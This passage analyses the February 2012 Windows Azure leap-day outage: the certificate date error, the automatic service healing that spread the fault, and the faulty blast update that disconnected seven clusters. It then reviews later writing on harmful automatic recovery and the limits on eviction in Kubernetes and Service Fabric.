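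Now suppose that 20 servers in a cluster of 1,000 show the same symptom in the same period. If hardware faults are independent, the expected number is one. The probability of exactly 20 is the number of ways to choose 20 servers from 1,000, multiplied by the chance that those 20 fail and the other 980 do not:

C(1000, 20) × 0.001^20 × 0.999^980 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−19

A shared software fault still has a probability of 0.0001, and one such fault can easily affect 20 servers. A shared fault is now the better explanation by a factor of almost 10^15.

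A shared fault becomes the better guess with far fewer than 20 failed servers. Seven are enough if a shared fault can be expected to hit at least that many, because the chance of seven or more independent hardware failures is about 0.00008, slightly less than the chance of a shared fault.

A host agent cannot make this comparison because it has information about only one server. All the agents could apply a sensible rule correctly and still be wrong together. The fabric controller received reports from the whole cluster, but it used the count only to decide when to stop. It did not revise the diagnosis, and every server in the Human Investigate state was still labeled as having a hardware fault.

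Real failure rates make hardware an even less likely cause. Vishwanath and Nagappan examined 14 months of repair records for more than 100,000 servers and found that about 8 per cent needed a hardware repair each year. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 servers would have about 80 repairs a year, or one every four or five days. The probability that a given server would need a repair in a 75-minute period is roughly 0.00001, nearly ninety times lower than the invented figure. Most of the repairs were to hard disks, and a failed disk does not always stop a guest agent from starting.

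The records may even overstate hardware faults. The researchers warn that a replaced part was not necessarily broken, because a failure elsewhere can raise a false alarm and lead technicians to replace the wrong component. These mistakes make hardware look less reliable than it is, which makes the next hardware diagnosis seem more plausible.

### Common cause and cascade

Engineers call several failures with one shared origin a common-cause failure. This matters in nuclear safety, where a plant may rely on two or three copies of the same device. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a 2007 guide to classifying such events, explains that if failures A and B are independent, the probability of both is P(A) × P(B), but if they have a common cause, the probability is usually higher. Anyone who assumes independence will then overestimate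 the plant's safety.

In one of the guide's examples, two pressure-relief valves fail to open because somebody set both to open at too high a pressure. The guide separates the root cause, here the wrong setting, from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In Azure, the root cause was the date calculation. The coupling factors were that every cluster ran guest agents with the same error and that leap day began everywhere at the same moment.

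The guide treats a cascade, in which one component's failure makes another fail, as a different type of dependence. For example, if a valve stays shut, the pump behind it can run dry and be damaged. The common cause alone is enough to explain the first wave of failures in the updating clusters. The other clusters had both a common cause and a cascade. Every server was exposed to the date error from the start, but most showed no symptom until service healing placed a new VM on them.

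The comparison with the pump is not exact, since a failed server did not damage its neighbours. The second server failed because of how the fabric controller responded to the first. Switching off that response was enough to stop this route of spread, so a simple count could protect a cluster even before anyone knew what was wrong with the guest agent.

### From the first alarm to the worldwide shutdown

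The alarms in the updating clusters alerted Microsoft's operations staff, who called in the fabric controller developers on duty. The root-cause analysis does not give the time when the staff noticed. Laing (2012), the head of Azure engineering, wrote in his first statement, *Windows Azure Service Disruption Update*, that operations became aware of the problem at 5:45 PM, half an hour after the threshold tripped. Both times could be right if the staff needed that long to see that the alarms had something in common, but Microsoft does not explain the difference.

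The developers identified the date error at 6:38 PM. According to Laing's statement, operations had learned of a problem 53 minutes earlier, when two-thirds of the time between the first failure and the diagnosis had passed. Microsoft does not describe how the developers found the error.

Most applications with several VMs were still available at this stage, though some had lost some capacity. Microsoft reported on its public status page that fewer than 3.8 per cent of services were affected and blamed "a cert issue triggered on 2/29/2012 GMT", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012). The website Data Center Knowledge had only this line to work from and guessed that leap day had caused a problem with a security certificate.

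At 6:55 PM Microsoft switched off service management in all clusters worldwide, which it had never done before. It wanted to keep customers from damaging applications that were still running and from trying to start VMs that could not work. The shutdown also closed off one way for the fault to reach healthy servers, since customers' requests had been placing VMs there that would fail.

Service healing, however, did not depend on customers' requests. It was already off in clusters that had reached their threshold, but Microsoft does not say whether its engineers also switched it off in the others. If they did not, the fault could have kept spreading there. Even without healing, a VM that a customer had started just before the shutdown could put its server in the Human Investigate state as late as 8:10 PM.

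## The repair that disconnected seven clusters, 29 February 2012

Microsoft's engineers switched off service management at 6:55 PM on 28 February. They then had to produce a guest agent that could create a certificate on leap day, and install that agent in every Compute cluster. By early morning they had repaired most of the clusters. The other seven received a different package, which was faulty.

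### A staged repair for most clusters

Microsoft gives these times for the main repair:

| Time (PST) | Step |
|---|---|
| 6:38 PM | Developers identify the date error |
| About 10:00 PM | The plan for testing and installing a new guest agent is ready |
| 11:20 PM | The corrected code is ready |
| 1:50 AM | Engineers finish testing it in a test cluster |
| 2:11 AM | Installation in one production cluster is complete, and engineers send the repair to all clusters |
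| 5:23 AM | Microsoft announces that service management is back in most clusters |

The correction was probably small, since one line of code can fix a date calculation like this. Planning took more than three hours and testing took two and a half. During the tests, engineers also tried the new agent in production clusters on VMs running Microsoft's own applications, so a mistake would have affected Microsoft before it affected customers.

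The last test before the general release was brief. The installation in the first production cluster ended at most 21 minutes after work in the test cluster did. The engineers must have shortened or skipped the usual rollout by update domain, which takes many hours, although Microsoft does not mention this. They still staged the release between clusters, starting with one before moving to the rest.

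Twenty-one minutes is also less than the 25 minutes that a host agent waits for a guest agent to respond before timing out. If the new guest agent had failed at start-up, the host agents in that cluster would not have recorded any timeouts by 2:11 AM. The absence of alarms was therefore not evidence that the repair worked. The engineers needed to see VMs report as healthy, which a working VM can do within minutes.

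Customers followed the repair on Microsoft's public status dashboard. *Microsoft Azure Global Outage Continues* (Sechrist, 2012) summarises the hourly updates. At 9:00 PM Microsoft reported that it had taken unspecified measures to stop the fault from spreading. It later described a gradual rollout in its North Central US region.

### Seven clusters between two versions

Most clusters had finished, or nearly finished, the update that was under way when leap day began, so the engineers could give them a corrected copy of the new guest agent. The other seven had only just started the update. Most of their servers still ran the old host and guest agents, and some ran the new ones. Both versions had the same date error.

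To repair these clusters, the engineers chose to go back to the old fabric controller and host agent and correct the old guest agent. They could instead have finished the update and installed the new host agent with the corrected new guest agent, as everywhere else.

Microsoft does not explain the choice. Most of the servers were still on the old version, so going back meant changing the version on fewer of them and avoided a large update during an outage. But the new version was already running in most clusters, and the engineers had just spent hours testing its corrected guest agent. Going back required a second corrected guest agent and another package. SentinelOne's *The Azure Outage*, an outside engineer's analysis, suggests that using the new version everywhere might have been better, but allows that Microsoft may have had an unpublished reason.

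Rolling back is usually the cautious choice because the previous version is known to have worked. Autopilot rolled back automatically when an update failed. But the engineers could not restore exactly what had run the day before, because the old guest agent would still have failed on leap day. They had to assemble a combination of software that had never been in service.

### A test without a network check

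The host agent uses a networking plugin to set up each VM's virtual network. Without the plugin, a VM can run but cannot exchange data with anything outside. The engineers' package contained the old host agent and, by mistake, the plugin written for the new one, which was incompatible with the old agent.

The engineers tested the package on a single server. They chose one that already had the new host agent and replaced that agent with the old one. The VMs on the server started and appeared healthy, but they had no working network connection, and nobody checked for one.

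The test result suggests that the guest agents' heartbeats, the platform's main sign of health, did not depend on the part of the network that the plugin sets up. A VM could therefore count as healthy while its customer's website was unreachable. The evening before, the platform had made the opposite mistake, classing working servers as broken because heartbeats were missing.

The test did fit the problem the engineers were trying to solve. VMs had been failing to start, and with the new package they started. To find out whether the package broke anything, the engineers would have had to test functions that had worked before the repair. A single outside request to a website on the test server would have exposed the fault.

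Testing more servers in the same way would not have revealed the problem, because this was another common-cause failure. The same package would have disconnected the VMs on every server, and a check that ignored networking would have passed them all.

### The blast update at 2:47 AM

According to Microsoft, the engineers "felt confident enough with the tests" to skip the usual slow rollout and use what it calls a blast update, which changes all the servers in a cluster at once. They may also have expected customers to notice little. Later that year, Microsoft wrote in an account of host updates that almost all changes to the host agent take effect without restarting the server.

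At 2:47 AM the engineers sent the package to all seven clusters, or roughly 7,000 servers if each cluster had the usual 1,000. Every VM in those clusters lost its network connection, whether or not the date error had affected it. Most of the servers were already running the old host agent, presumably with its matching plugin. Microsoft does not say why these servers needed the package too. The package may also have contained the corrected guest agent, which they all lacked.

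In the early morning, the blast update reached all the servers in seven clusters. The other clusters received the main repair, which did not contain the faulty combination. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption on February 29, 2012* (2012), a summary by an employee who was also an affected user, notes that most existing applications kept running throughout. Some accounts give the impression that the blast update reached all of Azure. Taylor (2012), in *Leap Year and Windows Azure Cloud Outage*, writes of seven servers in the middle of an update and a blast "across all servers", and puts it at 2:47 in the afternoon.

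Microsoft has not published the total number of clusters, so the share of the service that the blast update disconnected is unknown, but the damage was concentrated in some regions. Sechrist reports that the Compute problem affected 37 per cent of hosted applications in North Europe, 28 per cent in South Central US and 6.7 per cent in North Central US. He gives the time as 2:30 UTC, which would be eight hours before the blast update, but he probably means 2:30 PM UTC (6:30 AM PST), because Redmondmag's *Outages Hit Microsoft's Azure Cloud Platform* (2012) says that, according to the dashboard, the problem began at around 2:55 AM PST.

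Microsoft published the figure of fewer than 3.8 per cent at 9:00 PM on Tuesday, almost six hours before the blast update, so it is a poor guide to the size of the whole outage. News reports were still repeating it on Wednesday.

CRN's *Microsoft Azure Cloud Service Hit With Worldwide Outage* reports one customer's complaint on a message board. His company took online payments in Britain and Europe around the clock, and its websites went down at about 11:00 AM GMT (3:00 AM PST). He complained that the dashboard still displayed an assurance that deployed applications would continue to run. *Windows Azure Cloud Hit By Downtime* (Miller, 2012) quotes the full notice, which also included a warning that incoming traffic might not get through to some applications. Both parts were probably accurate, since the programs could keep running inside their VMs, but the distinction makes no difference to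 a company that sells over the Internet.

In his first statement, on Wednesday, Laing wrote that Microsoft had restored service to the majority of customers by 2:57 AM, ten minutes after the blast update. That may well be true, because most customers had nothing in the seven clusters. He added that some regions still had problems, but did not mention that one of Microsoft's repairs had caused them. Microsoft did not disclose this until it published the root-cause analysis on 9 March.

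### Applications that lost sign-in and messaging

The outage also affected applications in other clusters. The Access Control Service and Service Bus had VMs in the seven clusters, so applications that used these services for sign-in or messaging lost those functions.

Suppose an online shop runs in a healthy cluster and uses the Access Control Service for sign-in. Visitors can open the shop's front page, but when they try to sign in, the shop sends them to a service that does not respond. If the shop also uses Service Bus to send orders to its warehouse, the orders stop arriving. The shop's own VMs are healthy, so the fabric controller in its cluster has no fault to detect, and restarting or moving the VMs would not help.

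Redmondmag lists other failures from the dashboard, including the portal for managing Access Control and Caching, and the Azure Marketplace, which some customers in the United States could not log in to. Microsoft described these failures as limited to the regions with the Compute problem. Its later analysis is broader and counts every application that used the lost services as affected. An application outside those regions could be affected if it relied on a copy of the service in one of them.

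Spare VMs did not keep these services running. An application's update domains were presumably all in the same cluster, and the blast update disconnected them together.

### What staging would have changed

In a staged rollout, the engineers would have installed the same faulty package in one update domain at a time. If every application in a cluster had five update domains of equal size, a fifth of the VMs would have had no network connection after the first stage. Whether the fault spread further would have depended on the check before the second stage.

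1. If the check includes a request to the VMs from outside, it fails. The rollout stops with 20 per cent of the VMs disconnected, and each application keeps four-fifths of its capacity.
2. If the check relies only on the guest agents' heartbeats, it passes, as it did on the test server. The second stage raises the loss to 40 per cent, and after the fifth every VM is disconnected.

Staging alone would not have prevented the outage. The engineers' check could not detect the fault, so repeating it four times would have missed the fault each time. Even a correct check might not have stopped the rollout, because Azure's ordinary server updates continue when VMs stay unhealthy. Someone would have had to instruct the fabric controller to stop the rollout.

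A slow rollout gives people more time to notice a problem that the checks miss. Microsoft dated the start of the traffic problem to about eight minutes after the blast update, so the complete loss of seven clusters was evidently easy to see. The loss of one VM in five would have been less obvious, because an application with spare capacity might have kept serving its users and fewer customers would have complained.

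The limit of a fifth is also an average across applications. In the first stage, an application with two VMs would have lost half its capacity or none, and an application with one VM would have lost all of it or none. The fabric controller could not have divided the cluster into exact fifths either, because a single server can host VMs from different update domains.

As a faster alternative, the engineers could have updated one of the seven clusters first and checked it before continuing, as they had done in the main repair, where that stage took 21 minutes or less. A network check at that point would have limited the loss to one cluster in seven, or about 14 per cent of the servers. This is less than a fifth, but every application in the chosen cluster would have gone offline, whereas staging by update domain would have left most applications running with reduced capacity.

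The engineers could also have waited. At 2:47 AM, leap day had a little over 13 hours left in UTC, and the certificate failures would stop when it ended. Waiting would have kept failed VMs offline and service management switched off for most of a day, and engineers would still have had to return the servers in the Human Investigate state to use. But this deadline limited what they could gain by hurrying, and hurrying could do very little for the VMs that were already working.

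### The second blast update

The engineers produced a package with the right plugin and tested it at 3:40 AM, 53 minutes after the failure. This time they checked the VMs' network connections and other signs of health. At 5:40 AM they began installing it, again as a blast update.

Using the same shortcut again at 5:40 AM was less risky than using it at 2:47 AM, when the seven clusters still had many working VMs that a mistake could disconnect. By 5:40 AM no VM in those clusters was connected, so a staged rollout would have protected nobody's service and would have kept some customers offline for hours longer.

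A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90 of every 100 VMs in a cluster are working and ten are down. A blast update brings the ten back four hours earlier, on average, than a staged rollout, which is a gain of 40 VM-hours. If the package is faulty, the blast update disconnects all 90 working VMs. A staged rollout with a good check disconnects only a fifth of them, or 18. The blast update therefore costs another 72 VMs their connection, and if the repair takes five hours, the extra loss is 360 VM-hours. With *p* as the probability that the package is faulty, the blast update is worthwhile only if

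(1 − *p*) × 40 > *p* × 360

which means that *p* must be below 10 per cent. The engineers could hardly be that sure of a new combination of components after testing it on one server.

When all 100 VMs are already disconnected, the possible gain rises to 400 VM-hours and there are no working connections to lose. On these assumptions, a blast update is the better choice even if the package is quite likely to be faulty. But the calculation leaves out the time lost by installing another package that does not work, and other damage a faulty package could do, such as corrupting the servers and making the next repair harder. These risks made the test at 3:40 AM worth doing.

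| | Main repair | First blast update, 2:47 AM | Second blast update, 5:40 AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before general installation | A test cluster, some of Microsoft's own VMs and one production cluster | One server | Microsoft does not state the size of the test |
| Network check | Microsoft does not say | No | Yes |
| VMs beforehand | Most were working | Many were working | None had a network connection |
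| Result | New VMs could start again | Every VM lost its network connection | The clusters were largely working by 8:00 AM |

The better test need not have taken long. The second blast update came two hours after the second test began. If the engineers had spent another two hours testing before the first update, found the wrong plugin and replaced it, they could have installed a working package at about 5:00 AM. Customers with healthy VMs would have lost nothing, and the seven clusters would probably have recovered sooner.

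Fatigue may have contributed to the decision. SentinelOne points out that the engineers sent out the faulty package nine and a half hours after the first alerts, when they were probably exhausted and thought they were almost finished. Microsoft says only that the engineers overlooked the plugin in their eagerness to deploy the fix.

### Repair by hand until 1 March

By 8:00 AM, a little over five hours after the first blast update, the seven clusters were what Microsoft called "largely operational". But some servers had ended up in corrupted states after so many version changes. Microsoft does not say how many servers were corrupted or which changes had damaged them. Developers and operations staff spent the rest of the day restoring and checking these servers by hand.

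Customers had reason to see the recovery as slower than that. Redmondmag reports that by the middle of Wednesday Microsoft had recovered only somewhat more than half of the applications affected by the Compute problem. The company was still working on all three affected regions at 11:30 AM and had not finished at 2:30 PM. Both accounts can be true if a cluster counted as operational once most of its servers worked, while the applications on the remaining servers stayed down. At 5:25 PM, Microsoft announced that service management was fully back in North Europe and back for most customers in South Central US.

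In its last update on the incident, at 2:15 AM on 1 March, Microsoft reported that all Azure services were healthy. In *Windows Azure Service Disruption Resolved*, Laing confirmed that the outage was over in all regions and promised an analysis within ten days.

The incident lasted 34 hours and 15 minutes, from the first failed certificate at 4:00 PM on 28 February to the final update. iTnews' *Microsoft issues Azure credits for leap day outage* calls it a 34-hour outage, but most customers lost service for much less of that time or not at all. A little over two-thirds of the incident came after the first blast update, and the last ten hours and 15 minutes came after leap day had ended in UTC.

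## What Microsoft and outside engineers concluded, 2012 and 2013

Microsoft's root-cause analysis, *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012), gives times to the minute but not the number of customers who lost service. The only worldwide figure is the early one from the status dashboard, fewer than 3.8 per cent of hosted services (customers' applications).

Microsoft did not define the 3.8 per cent figure. Two hours before publishing it, the company had warned on its dashboard of reduced capacity in "a limited number" of running applications, according to Information Age. The figure therefore probably covers applications that had lost at least one VM, including many that still worked. It cannot include the loss of service management, because that affected every customer by then.

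### What customers experienced

The British government's CloudStore, a new website for buying cloud services, ran on Azure and was among the sites that went down. Its team announced on Twitter at 12:22 PM GMT (4:22 AM PST) that the site was unavailable, and at 5:40 PM GMT that it was back. These times suggest that CloudStore was in one of the seven disconnected clusters, which had failed an hour and a half before the first message and were largely working again by 4:00 PM GMT. No published account confirms that CloudStore was in one of them.

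The CloudStore team blamed a power failure. The next day, ITPro's *Windows Azure failed the leap year test* attributed the outage to the leap-year error instead, relying on Laing's first statement. If CloudStore was in the seven clusters, that explanation was incomplete, because Laing's statement did not mention the faulty repair package.

The dashboard was of limited help. Microsoft ran it on two separate infrastructures so that it would survive the failure of either, but heavy traffic and load switching made it unavailable at times. It showed the health of more than 60 services by region, without a summary. Schwartz, in *Microsoft Promises Better Communication After Azure Leap Day Outage*, writes that hourly updates failed to appear. But Microsoft admits only that the updates were often generic or repetitive, and Sechrist, writing on the day of the outage, could follow them hour by hour.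 CRN quoted one customer who had watched the dashboard all day and complained that it never showed an estimated repair time. Many customers telephoned instead and faced long waits.

Microsoft gave every customer of Compute, Access Control, Service Bus and Caching a 33 per cent credit for the billing month of the outage, whether or not the outage had affected them. Customers did not have to prove a loss, but the credit depended on the size of their bill rather than on the damage they suffered. Schwartz remarks that such credits rarely make up for the cost of downtime.

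### Microsoft's remedies

The analysis ends with a list of improvements. Most are intentions, worded as "we are taking steps", but Microsoft had already reviewed its code for similar errors.

| Step in the outage | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|
| The guest agent calculates a date that does not exist | Test for time-related errors and improve the tools that search code for them |
| The host agent waits 75 minutes before reporting a failure | Classify errors better, so that they raise an alert and start recovery quickly ("fail fast") |
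| The host agent mistakes a software fault for a hardware fault | Distinguish the two and isolate the fault before it spreads |
| Microsoft switches off all service management | Build finer controls that can disable some functions and leave others running |
| Applications lose sign-in and messaging | Restore shared services such as Access Control and Service Bus first |
| Repeated version changes leave servers corrupted | Improve internal tools so that recovery from intermediate states is more predictable |

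Fixing the slow detection helps only if the wrong diagnosis is fixed too. If the host agent had failed fast but still attributed the fault to hardware, service healing would have started sooner and spread the fault faster. Microsoft does not explain how it would distinguish hardware faults from software faults. One way would be for the guest agent to contact the host agent before creating its certificate, so that it could report an error and the host agent would not have to infer the cause from a lack of contact.

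With finer controls, Microsoft could have blocked only the functions that create VMs. Customers could still have done things that need no new certificate, such as stopping their applications.

Restoring shared services first shortens an outage for the applications that depend on them but does not prevent it. Microsoft could also have spread Access Control and Service Bus over more clusters, so that losing seven would not have stopped them, but the list does not include this.

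It also contains no explicit commitment to stop blast updates, stage emergency repairs, or check network connections before installing one. The omission is striking because a blast update had disconnected every VM in seven clusters. Microsoft writes that "people make mistakes" and that its job is to mitigate them. It may have changed its internal rules without announcing the change, and it had a reasonable case for using a blast update the second time, when no working connections remained to protect.

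Outsiders cannot check any of this against Microsoft's logs. The analysis is most convincing where Microsoft admits something embarrassing, such as the missing network check. It is less useful for judging the scale of the damage, because Microsoft does not say how many clusters reached the threshold or how many servers were wrongly taken out of use. It may also leave out some of the services that failed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Windows Azure; Microsoft Blames Leap Year* (2012) reports that the dashboard listed SQL Azure Reporting as unavailable in parts of Europe, and the analysis does not mention that service. But the dashboard dated the problem to before leap day, so it may have had another cause.

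### The Scalyr engineers' reading

The analysis on SentinelOne's website first appeared on the blog of Scalyr, whose engineers wrote about cloud computing. The writer admits having no special knowledge of Azure and works from Microsoft's account, so the article offers judgement but no new evidence.

Its main idea is that the calendar is a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops everything else. Microsoft had separate datacentres with separate hardware and software, but they all entered leap day at the same moment. The writer sees no good way around this. Running servers on local time would be messy and spread the failures over only a few hours. A test cluster with its clock set several days ahead would take a lot of work to maintain.

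A few hours might have mattered more than the writer allows. If clusters had run on local time, one in East Asia would have entered leap day about 14 hours before one in the central United States. Microsoft needed less than three hours to find the error and just over ten to install a correction in its first production cluster. Local time would in effect have given the date a staged rollout, but it would also have made every comparison between clocks harder.

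In February 2013, Azure had another worldwide failure tied to a date. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* describes how encrypted connections to Storage, which the leap-day error had not affected, failed because a certificate had expired. Searching code for faulty date calculations would not have prevented this, since even a correctly calculated expiry date takes effect everywhere at once.

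The Scalyr writer advises against major changes on leap days and other unusual dates, just as many companies avoid them near holidays. Had Microsoft followed this advice in 2012, it would have had no half-updated clusters to repair, but without the update the first alarms would have come later.

The article praises Microsoft for the cluster threshold and draws from it a general rule that software should limit the rate of dangerous actions. Marking a server as bad is dangerous because it reduces capacity and disrupts the VMs on that server. A few bad servers are normal, but when there are many, the software should stop and alert a person. The writer also recalls a production service that began deleting database records because of a bug, and thinks a cap or an alert on deletions would have caught it much sooner.

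Azure's threshold applied to the total number of servers in the Human Investigate state, however long they had taken to get there, so it was not strictly a rate limit. A rate limit such as Autopilot's slows a mistaken repair, while a limit on the total stops it, even when failures accumulate gradually.

Protective limits can themselves cause problems. To prevent cascading failures, Microsoft's network had a "safety valve" that capped the number of connections. In July 2012, a cluster in Western Europe lost its Internet connection for 2 hours and 24 minutes. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Interruption in Western Europe Resolved* attributes the outage to a misconfigured network device and to previously unknown problems in other equipment, which were triggered when the connection limit was reached. A limit needs to be tested at the point where it takes effect, because a system rarely reaches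 that point in normal use.

For emergencies, the SentinelOne article recommends the simplest repair. Engineers should change a setting instead of producing a new version of the software if that is enough, and produce one new version instead of two if one will do. They should also practise building, testing and installing an urgent correction, and write down the steps so that a tired junior colleague could follow them at three in the morning. In 2012, a correction that sounds like one line of code took 13 hours to reach most clusters. With practice, engineers might have saved some of that time without skipping any tests.

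### "Do no harm": the 2013 paper

In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2013), most of them at Microsoft Research, place the outage in a wider pattern and argue that automatic recovery often amplifies failures. They adapt a maxim from medicine: when something has failed, doing less, or even nothing, may be better than risking a catastrophe. They reject doing nothing as a general policy because they still want systems to recover.

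They discuss six outages in three groups:

| Outage | Initial problem | What recovery did | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, September 2009 | Google took a few servers offline and underestimated the load on the rest | Overloaded request routers sent their traffic to others until all were overloaded | Misguided admission control |
| Facebook, September 2010 | A database contained an invalid setting | Users' software kept requesting a fresh copy and overwhelmed the database | Misidentified failure scope |
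| Skype, December 2010 | A bug crashed 20 per cent of users' programs, including many that served as directories | The remaining directories became overloaded and shut down | Misguided admission control |
| Microsoft datacentre, March 2011 | Servers tried to process a backlog of old jobs all at once | Monitoring declared the busy servers dead, and others became overloaded copying their data | Resource contention |
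| Amazon EC2, April 2011 | A network fault cut storage servers off from their copies | The servers all looked for space for new copies and used it up | Resource contention |
| Windows Azure, February 2012 | New VMs could not start | The fabric controller recreated VMs on healthy servers, where they failed again | Misidentified failure scope |

Admission control means refusing new work when a system is overloaded. It protects one server but can push the load onto others, so the researchers recommend that a server keep working at a steady rate and turn away only the excess. For contention, they recommend throttling. Amazon's storage servers, for example, would have recovered if fewer had looked for space at the same time.

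Misidentified failure scope covers repairs that treat the wrong cause or treat a widespread fault as local. Facebook's software treated only its own copy of the setting as bad, when the original was bad too. After engineers corrected the original, the overloaded database still failed to answer. The software treated this as more invalid settings and sent more requests, until Facebook shut the whole system down. Guo and colleagues consider repairs that restart jobs elsewhere especially dangerous, because they can carry the fault along.

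They also describe two related problems. Recovery can hide a fault until the system has lost its reserves. In a group of Google servers, one copy could never join because somebody had misspelled its name. The group kept working without it, so nothing seemed wrong, but it could survive only one failure instead of two.

A failure can also grow as it passes from one service to another. When 13 per cent of Amazon's storage volumes failed, 41 per cent of its databases stopped, because each database used several volumes. If volumes fail independently, a database with four has a probability of losing at least one of

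1 − 0.87^4 ≈ 0.43

which is close to the actual figure. Guo and colleagues suggest dividing machines into small groups, or "containers", in which each service depends only on others in the same group. In Azure, this would have kept the failure of Access Control in the seven clusters from reaching applications elsewhere.

The researchers call such failures of recovery "a common problem". Their cases show how recovery can do damage, even at large, experienced companies, but they selected the outages and do not say how many they examined. They also do not count successful repairs, which rarely lead to a public report. Gray's estimate for Tandem's hardware suggests that successful repairs may far outnumber failed ones. Five of the six descriptions rely on the companies' own accounts, and the paper gives no source for the sixth, Microsoft's outage of March 2011.

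### Did the fault spread "ad infinitum"?

Guo and colleagues write that Azure kept recreating VMs on healthy servers "ad infinitum until catastrophic failure occurred". Their only source for the case is Microsoft's analysis, but Microsoft contradicts them by describing a cluster threshold that switched off service healing. The paper never mentions this threshold.

The clusters being updated reached the threshold after 75 minutes, before any recreated VM could have failed three times. In other clusters, the fault did spread from server to server, but Microsoft does not say how far. Most applications with several VMs were still available when the developers found the error. Eight hours later, the engineers' package, which the paper also leaves out, caused the complete loss of seven clusters.

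The phrase "ad infinitum" describes what service healing would have attempted without a threshold, at least until the cluster ran out of servers or leap day ended. But Azure already had a version of the remedy the researchers propose. The case is therefore evidence both that automatic repair can do harm and that a limit can stop a harmful repair.

The outage also raises a problem for the paper's advice that recovery software should stop so that people can fix the real fault by hand. In 2012 the software stopped, people took over, and one of their repairs disconnected VMs that had been working. "Do no harm" would have been good advice for the engineers too, but the paper applies it only to automatic recovery.

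### Finding the loop in time

The researchers suggest identifying harmful repairs by looking for feedback loops, in which a repair causes more of the failures that trigger it. They borrow a method from system dynamics, the study of how systems change over time. A diagram connects the main quantities with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that an increase in the first quantity increases the second, and a minus sign means that an increase in the first reduces the second. A loop reinforces itself if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and otherwise stabilises the system.

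In the Skype outage, fewer directories meant more disconnected users (−). Those users made more attempts to connect (+), which put more users on each remaining directory (+). A directory shut down when its users exceeded a certain number, leaving fewer directories (−). The loop has two minus signs, so it reinforced itself.

Azure's loop can be drawn the same way. More failed servers led to more recreated VMs (+), which led to more failed starts (+), which led to more failed servers (+). The cluster threshold broke the link between failed servers and recreated VMs. Skype's limit had the opposite effect because it removed an overloaded directory while its users kept looking for another. A limit can end this kind of loop if it stops the repair, but it can drive the loop if it only removes the overloaded machine.

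Guo and colleagues want recovery software to take account of how it identified each failure, so that it can detect such a loop and do nothing, but they do not give a procedure. In Azure, the fabric controller could have kept a history for each VM and stopped healing when a VM failed on a second server in the same way as on the first. This rule could have stopped healing no earlier than 6:30 PM, only eight minutes before the developers found the error, but it would not have needed many servers to fail first. In the invented example of a cluster with a threshold of 50, healing would have stopped with 25 servers out of use instead of 105.

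The researchers openly question how recovery software could ever know enough about a large system to judge whether it is doing more harm than good. The quantities in their diagrams describe the whole system, but design documents mostly describe single machines. The relationships between these quantities also change under load. For example, a queue first causes delays, then starts to drop requests once it is full.

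They tried to build a model automatically by slowing down parts of their own storage system and watching what else changed. This exposed a shared queue that could carry a failure from one zone to another. It also produced false connections, because a slowed machine sends less work to the next one, which then looks less busy. Testing is also limited because engineers find it hard to simulate many related failures under a heavy load. Watching the live system requires monitoring that stays fast and accurate while the system is failing.

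Audience members pressed Guo on these points when he presented the paper at the workshop. According to William Jannen's summary of the session in *HotOS XIV* (2013), a collection of reports on the workshop, one participant asked how easy it is to tell whether an action will do harm. Guo replied that it is not easy and that no single solution exists. Another participant objected that a cloud that switches to a safe state may process no jobs and earn no money, so its owner might prefer to risk a cascade. Guo accepted the concern.

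John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, wondered whether the real problem was that recovery code runs too rarely for anyone to debug it. This only partly fits Azure, because service healing ran whenever a server broke. Microsoft therefore had plenty of practice with it, but much less with a fault that followed the VMs to their new servers.

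## Later limits on automatic repair and emergency changes, 2014 onwards

Azure's cluster threshold either let service healing run at full speed or stopped it. Kubernetes, an open-source system many companies use to run programs on groups of servers, can also slow its repairs.

### How Kubernetes slows down

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are small groups of containers that each package a program with the files it needs. A component called the node controller checks each server's state every five seconds. If a server's heartbeats stop, the controller marks its condition as unknown, waits five minutes by default and then begins to evict the server's pods so that Kubernetes can start replacements on other servers.

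The *Nodes* page of the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation gives the default limits on eviction. These limits depend on how many servers are unhealthy in an availability zone, a part of the provider's datacentres meant to fail independently of the other parts.

| Unhealthy servers | Default speed of eviction |
|---|---|
| Less than 55 per cent of a zone | At most one server every 10 seconds |
| At least 55 per cent of a zone, in a cluster of more than 50 servers | At most one server every 100 seconds |
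| At least 55 per cent of a zone, in a cluster of 50 servers or fewer | None |
| All of one zone, while other zones still have healthy servers | At most one server every 10 seconds |
| All servers in all zones | None |

Eviction returns to its normal speed when a whole zone fails, because customers pay for several zones so that their work can move when one goes down. If every server in every zone stops responding, the controller treats this as a failure of its own connection and leaves the pods where they are. In a cluster with only one zone, the two situations are indistinguishable. If all the servers in such a cluster stop responding, the controller cancels all evictions, according to *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

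Older Kubernetes documentation dates this logic to version 1.4, in which the controller began checking the state of all servers before evicting pods from any of them. The developers designed this for cases where many servers lose contact because the central controller has a network problem. When enough servers stop sending heartbeats, the controller no longer treats the missing heartbeats as evidence that each server has failed. Azure's fabric controller also counted failures in 2012, but it still classified every affected server as having broken hardware.

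Kubernetes's default settings would not have contained a fault that spreads as the date error did. Kubernetes can evict the pods of one server every ten seconds, or 450 servers in 75 minutes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 105 of 1,000 servers had failed after 225 minutes and 425 would have failed after 300. Both figures are below the 55 per cent threshold, so eviction would have continued at its normal speed.

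Kubernetes has a different protection against that sort of fault, because it uses a server's own heartbeats to determine whether the server is healthy. A container that fails to start does not by itself make the server unhealthy, whereas in Azure one unresponsive VM was enough for a server to be marked as faulty. The limits only slow or stop eviction, so cluster operators who want a person notified have to set up an alert themselves.

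### Service Fabric's ladder from reboot to triage

Microsoft's Service Fabric, a platform for applications made up of many small services, can follow repair rules that its operators write. One sample set of rules goes from Reboot to Reimage, then to Heal, and finally to Triage, which requires a person. This sequence is much the same as Autopilot's, except that in the last step someone has to investigate, not just swap the hardware.

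A rule can take account of earlier errors and earlier attempts to fix them. In one example, the software takes a server out of use for up to eight hours if the same file-system error has occurred at least three times in 30 minutes. To avoid repeating the same remedy over and over, it does this only if it has not already done so in the past eight hours.

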